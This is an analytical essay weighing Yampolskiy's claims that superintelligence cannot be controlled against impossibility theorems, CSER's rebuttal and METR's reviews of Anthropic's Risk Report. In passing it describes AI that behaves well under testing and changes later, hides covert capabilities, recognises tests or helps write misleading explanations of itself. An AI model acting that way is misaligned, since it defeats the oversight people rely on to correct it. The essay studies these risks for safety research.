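Yampolskiy also gives a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's particular actions, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false. Yampolskiy allows that people may still do better than random guessing.

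The proof has a small gap. Someone who runs a second copy of a chess program can predict all its moves without being any good at chess, provided the program always plays the same move in the same position. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, makes the same argument as the proof, with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as its example. But it adds that the person must predict the moves "without machine aid".

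A larger problem is that little follows from the proof. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves but knew it would try to win. As a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move but more sure of the result. How much people can predict also depends on the setting. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a beginner who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

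Neither example shows that a superintelligence would be safe. The programmers could expect a win because they had chosen the goal. If a superintelligence has the wrong goal, the same reasoning predicts that it will achieve that goal. It would also act in the wider world instead of being confined to a board. Its safety depends on what it is trying to do and how much it can affect, and the proof does not address either.

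People can also check some results that they could not have produced themselves. Many people who can't solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished one is correct. Checking an AI's plan for running an economy would be much harder. Yampolskiy argues in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* that anything used to check an AI needs checking too, and so on without end. Tests can catch an AI in a lie but can't show that it will never lie, because it may behave well during testing and change later. These are good reasons never to be completely certain that an AI is safe, but they rule out control only if control requires complete certainty.

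### Small steps and perpetual safety

Perry asked whether people could keep AI aligned as its capability increased in small steps. Under one proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, people would build a series of AI systems, each slightly more capable than the last, and use other systems to help keep each new one aligned. Nobody would then have to bring a superintelligence under control in a single step.

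Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that this was a great proposal, but he worried that more steps and more agents would mean more chances for error. He also doubted that there was anything stable to preserve, since people's values can be unsafe and change over a lifetime. For example, he no longer wants what he wanted when he was six.

In the paper he goes further and argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is. People would then need a controlled "super-superintelligence" before they could build a controlled superintelligence, which is absurd. But Yampolskiy assumes his premise without proving it, and supporters of small steps reject it because they expect people to oversee each system with the help of slightly weaker ones.

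His worry about accumulating errors also underlies his idea of a "perpetual safety machine". He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that researchers might verify a system to 99.9%, and get closer to 100% with more resources, but would never reach it. He said humanity needs "a hundred percent indefinitely".

Perry had asked whether very high confidence might be enough. Yampolskiy answered that a system making a billion decisions a minute would be guaranteed to fail on its first day. At that speed, even a failure rate of one in a trillion decisions would produce more than one failure a day on average. He said that when ordinary computer security fails, somebody loses a credit card number and gets a new one, which is not comparable to losing humanity.

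The calculation counts failures, most of which are not catastrophes. Fridman objected that it is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI destroying civilization. Yampolskiy replied that the damage is proportionate to the system's capabilities. That is a reason to expect worse failures from more capable systems, but it doesn't show that one of those failures must become fatal before anyone can correct it.

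He also asked Perry whether anyone should have developed nuclear weapons if they had known for certain that a test would ignite the whole atmosphere. Perry agreed there would have been no point. But the comparison assumes that disaster is certain, and Yampolskiy's proofs show at most that safety can't be guaranteed.

Small risks can add up to near-certain disaster over a long enough time, but they don't have to. The following figures are the author's own illustration and describe no real system. If AI has a constant 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 9.5% in 100 years and 63% in 1,000, and it keeps rising toward 100%. Suppose instead the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year. The yearly risks never add up to more than 2%, so the total chance of catastrophe stays below 2% forever,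 although no year is perfectly safe.

The comparison with perpetual motion fails here. Conservation of energy rules out any machine that produces energy from nothing, but no known law prevents AI risk from falling quickly enough to keep the total small. Whether it will fall that quickly depends on research and engineering, and Yampolskiy has reasons to be pessimistic. He told Fridman that ten times the computing power makes an AI perform better, but giving a safety organization ten times the money doesn't produce ten times the safety. If capability keeps growing faster than safety, the yearly risk could rise.

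A commenter on the forum essay *Designing for perpetual control* accepted that people can't for long control entities much more intelligent than themselves, but said that humanity also seems to be a "perpetual learning machine". It keeps changing too, and could destroy itself with advanced technology. Humanity can't guarantee 100% safety even without AI, so the fairer test is how much a superintelligence would increase or reduce the danger.

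Yampolskiy doesn't keep to the 100% standard himself. He writes that for existential dangers "there is no such thing as partial safety", but also that trading some of an AI's capability for some control could be very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk". He suggests combining many narrow AI services, which together might do the work of an AGI while leaving people partly in control.

These statements are consistent only if the limited-risk system is not superintelligent. That fits his current preference for narrow tools, but it leaves open how capable an AI can become before the risk is too high, and nothing in his proofs establishes that limit.

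### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the control problem can be solved. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that makers of cars and drugs have to show their products are safe, while AI companies can deploy whatever they want and he has to explain how it will kill everyone. Fridman answered that the technology is young and regulation is lagging.

Yampolskiy's demand is reasonable when somebody proposes to build a superintelligence. A company doesn't earn the right to take the risk just because its critics can't prove that disaster is certain. But he claims that nobody could ever show superintelligence to be safe, not just that nobody has, and he bears the burden of proving that claim.

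Early in the paper he writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence". By the end he says that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible could definitively disprove his findings. This asks too much of his critics, who can refute a proof by finding a faulty step in it, without proving the opposite.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of and every possible design for a mind. That includes human minds, some of which are nice and wish they were nicer. A single working design would refute the claim. Yudkowsky still thought the most likely outcome was that the problem could be solved but nobody would get around to solving it in time. That view would justify much of Yampolskiy's alarm without any proof of impossibility.

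He also quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw little evidence that alignment is impossible. Christiano argued that within ten years people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem or prove it unsolvable, and that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is. The forum essay *The Control Problem* suggests instead that two decades without a solution should count as evidence that alignment is impossible, and recalls Leonardo da Vinci's scorn for people who sought perpetual motion.

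Those decades without a solution are stronger evidence that none exists if people were trying hard to find one. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the subject was "pure science fiction" when he started, with no funding and no journals, so the early years are weak evidence. The lack of a solution should become stronger evidence as the field gains money and talent. Even then, it might mean only that the problem is messy. Christiano expected a messy problem to turn into a long list of relatively easy tasks. Yampolskiy expects each solution to expose more problems, and says that safety papers often offer a toy solution along with ten new difficulties.

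In the same interview with Fridman, he described a policy under which developers would pause until they had a specified set of safety capabilities, such as being able to explain a system and predict its intermediate steps. If someone achieves those capabilities, development resumes, and if they are impossible, the pause becomes a permanent ban. Governments could adopt this rule without accepting any of his proofs, but they would have to choose the standard, and demanding 100% safety forever would amount to a ban from the first day.

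## Do theorems from computer science and other fields rule out safe AI?

Yampolskiy's 2022 paper surveys impossibility results and argues from them by reduction, a standard method in computer science. If solving problem A would also solve problem B, and B is unsolvable, then A is unsolvable too. Here A is the control of superintelligence, and Yampolskiy looks for B in thirteen fields, from control theory to astronomy, and then in AI safety research itself. He writes that a solution to the control problem would imply that several established results are wrong, which he considers highly unlikely.

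A reduction works only if control requires a solution to B in the exact form that somebody has proved unsolvable. Some of Yampolskiy's entries can't meet this condition because they contain no theorem. The one for engineering is the maxim that anything that can fail will fail. The one for cybersecurity consists of two quotations about who might misuse or monopolize AI. He also proposes that capability and control trade off like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, but he offers no inequality like Heisenberg's. He warns readers that working with quotations forced him to cherry-pick, and asks them to read the originals. The entry for computer science does contain a theorem, and other researchers have built a detailed argument on it.

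### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing's 1936 proof, which Yampolskiy takes as his model, is about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever. If a checker could answer correctly for every program and input, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can be right about every program.

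Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used Turing's result to show that nobody can write a perfect checker for harm either. They need only a two-line program, which takes another program T and its input I:

```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

The second line stands for any action that hurts people. The computer reaches it only if T finishes, and T itself does no harm because it runs in isolation. So `halt_harm` hurts people exactly when T finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used on `halt_harm` to find out whether T finishes, for any T and I. That would solve the halting problem, so there is no perfect harm checker.

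Henry Gordon Rice had proved the general version in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, if it concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for all programs. Examples include whether a program ever harms anyone and whether it ever prints the word "hello".

Alfonseca and colleagues move from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Predicting everything it might do would then require predicting what every program might do. They conclude that total containment is impossible.

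But their definition of containment requires more than safety. The guard has to stop the AI whenever its action would harm people and let it act in every other case. Without the second requirement, the proof fails. Given the precise definition of harm that Alfonseca and colleagues assume, a guard could let through only the actions it can prove harmless and block the rest. Such a guard would never let a harmful action through, though it might block so many harmless ones that the AI became useless. The theorem therefore shows that perfect safety requires giving up some usefulness, but not how much.

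Alfonseca and colleagues claim less about practice than their title suggests. They accept approximate checkers with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They also point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it concerns an engineering question that the theorem doesn't settle.

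### Checking particular programs

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The paper points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers only need to check the particular programs they build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have formally verified an operating system, and they can write code to be easier to check.

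Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be so restricted. They illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can solve it. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer even for machines with five internal states. The record holder, found in 1989, ran for 47,176,870 steps, but it was still unknown whether about 40 rival machines would ever stop.

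In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the 1989 machine was the champion, even though the general problem is unsolvable. The proof took 35 years, and the difficulty rises quickly, since the six-state record was already more than 10^18267 symbols in 2010. An AI model is vastly larger than either machine. But busy beavers are the hardest programs of their size to predict, and CSER notes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

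CSER is less convincing when it suggests that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. AI agents now routinely write and run their own code. They write it for a purpose, so it isn't arbitrary, but engineers can't inspect it all in advance. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

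Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe how developers might build an AI that is proved to be aligned. The developers would start with a small set of components and operations that they had already proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems, all aligned by construction.

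One of their examples is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always finishes after a fixed amount of calculation. If its input is *L* bits long, a computer could in principle test all 2^*L* possible inputs, but this is infeasible in practice. An input of 300 bits, or less than forty characters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A "judge function" checks each output, and the system substitutes a harmless default for any output that fails the check.

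How well the filter works depends on the judge, which would have to capture human values, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining it is the main difficulty. The guarantee also covers only a single output. An AI agent runs its model repeatedly, feeding the results back in, so it may never reach a final result for the judge to inspect. Forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps would make it possible to check the agent's alignment, but wouldn't make the agent aligned.

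In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider sides with Yampolskiy and gives five reasons why people can't completely control a superintelligence. Two of them are Yampolskiy's order to disobey and the containment theorem. A better one concerns an AI that acts only when it can prove that the results will be good, and that aims to build a more powerful successor. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. If the successor reasons in the same system or a stronger one, the first AI can't prove that the successor's conclusions are trustworthy.

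This is a real obstacle to one plan for safe self-improvement, the case that worries Yampolskiy most. The first AI cannot prove that its successor can be trusted in everything, but it might still prove that the successor will stay within certain limits, or rely on strong evidence that falls short of proof.

Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Since that is unattainable, Haider recommends monitoring, human oversight and formal verification, even though verification is imperfect. CSER's researchers also want practical safety work to continue, so the two sides would fund many of the same projects.

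### Will the first AGI be an arbitrary program?

Yampolskiy knows the objection about particular programs. He notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs", and he says safety researchers are right in theory that they could design an AI to be checkable. He replies that the first AGI probably won't come from people who try. A top machine learning conference draws about 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there may draw 100. He then supposes, generously, that each safety researcher is ten times as productive as anyone else. The chance that safety-minded people build the first AGI is then

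(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) = 1,000 / 10,900 ≈ 9%.

That leaves a 91% chance of what he calls an "arbitrary AI", which someone built in whatever way was easiest.

Yampolskiy's reply replaces a theorem with a forecast about who will build AGI. The forecast also depends heavily on how many attendees care about safety. If 1,000 of the 10,000 did, the same formula would give 10,000 / 19,000, or about 53%. Nor do conference attendees have equal chances of building AGI. Only a few companies can afford the computing power, so their policies matter much more than a head count. That could make the true figure higher or lower, since a company can employ many safety researchers and overrule them.

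Even if the forecast is right, Rice's theorem doesn't apply in the way Yampolskiy needs. He uses "arbitrary" for an AI that nobody designed to be safe. In Rice's theorem, the word means that a single procedure must work for every possible program. An AI built carelessly is still one particular program, and the theorem doesn't imply that it can't be checked. Some particular programs have properties that nobody can prove from a given set of axioms, but Yampolskiy gives no reason to think AGI must be one of them.

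Yampolskiy has a better argument in a passage he quotes from Stuart Russell, who wrote that people would be "toast" if they had to control a highly intelligent machine that came to them as a black box. Today's AI models are more like that box than like CSER's one-line program, because developers train them on data and don't write their inner workings by hand. Even the most safety-minded companies build models this way, which makes checking very hard whoever builds AGI. Yampolskiy could have made this point without Rice's theorem or the 9%.

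### Regulators, voters and chess players

Control theory is the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. In one of its results, the Good Regulator Theorem, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people would need a model of a superintelligence to control it, and argues that they can't have such a model.

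But useful regulators don't have to be the best possible. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without modeling the weather or the furniture. It turns on the heat only after the room has become too cold, so it always makes small errors. Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby, who showed that a regulator of this kind can never be 100% effective. This would rule out controlling superintelligence only if a small error could be fatal, so the argument again depends on Yampolskiy's demand for perfect safety.

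Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns voting. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent group ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that always turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking will sometimes ignore a unanimous preference, sometimes let opinions about a third option decide between two others, or make one voter a dictator.

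Arrow's theorem would be a problem for an AI that had to act on a complete ranking of humanity's wishes, as it is for every parliament. Control requires much less. People don't need a full ranking to rule out extinction, which almost everyone puts near the bottom. They would need some way to decide which of an AI's actions to reverse. Arrow's theorem implies that any way of deciding will have flaws, but people would still be making the decisions.

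The last of these results concerns AI that learns what people want by watching them. Yampolskiy quotes Russell's example of two people playing chess, one of whom usually loses, "but not on purpose". An observer who knew nothing about people could explain every move by assuming either that the loser wanted to win and played badly or that the loser wanted to lose and played well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proved that an observer can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it by behavior alone, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A machine that learned only by watching could end up pursuing badly wrong goals.

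Armstrong and Mindermann's proof only rules out learning people's goals without any assumptions about people. They say an AI also needs some assumptions that don't come from observation. Developers can supply some, such as that chess players usually try to win, and an AI can ask people what they want. If an assumption is mistaken, a powerful AI that acted on it could do great damage.

### Explaining and verifying real systems

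The gaps in these arguments don't mean that anyone can check a real AI model. Yampolskiy discussed that practical problem on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in February 2024. One argument in his 2022 paper for the limits of explanation is that a person can't fully understand some other minds because they have far more possible states than the finite number a human mind has.

By that standard people don't fully understand a laptop either, yet technicians can often find out why one crashed. People understand complicated things by leaving out most of the detail. With an advanced AI, the details they leave out may be the dangerous ones, especially if the AI is deceptive and helps to write the explanation. Using a second AI to check the first one's explanation raises again the problem of the endless chain of checkers that Yampolskiy described to Fridman.

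Yampolskiy accepts that an average person with a pencil, paper and infinite time could probably work out anything. But he objects that nobody has infinite time, and no human could verify a billion-page proof. This is a practical limit, and software can already check proofs too long for people. Somebody still has to make sure the software checked the right statement, which for AI safety requires defining "harmless" mathematically.

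AI companies don't offer proofs of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) based its case on a chain of judgments, such as that the company's models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It acknowledged that these judgments could be wrong, since the models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognize tests more often than the company believed. It also included a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, evaluated the assessment.

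In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

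A risk that is low because AI capabilities are limited may not stay low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in the METR report on how fast task lengths are doubling, that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure as they grew. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

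All this is evidence that AI is hard to verify, which is a weaker claim than Yampolskiy's. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Better monitoring and closer access could make a future assessment more reliable, but neither would help if a theorem ruled the task out. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, but this obstacle isn't technical, and a government could require disclosure.

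The review also gives little support for optimism, because the evaluators couldn't confidently rule out misalignment even in these models, which are far easier cases than a superintelligence. METR's findings are consistent with both possibilities that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He writes that if safety mainly takes operational excellence and people who care, Anthropic could probably manage it. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks "things look rather grim for everyone".
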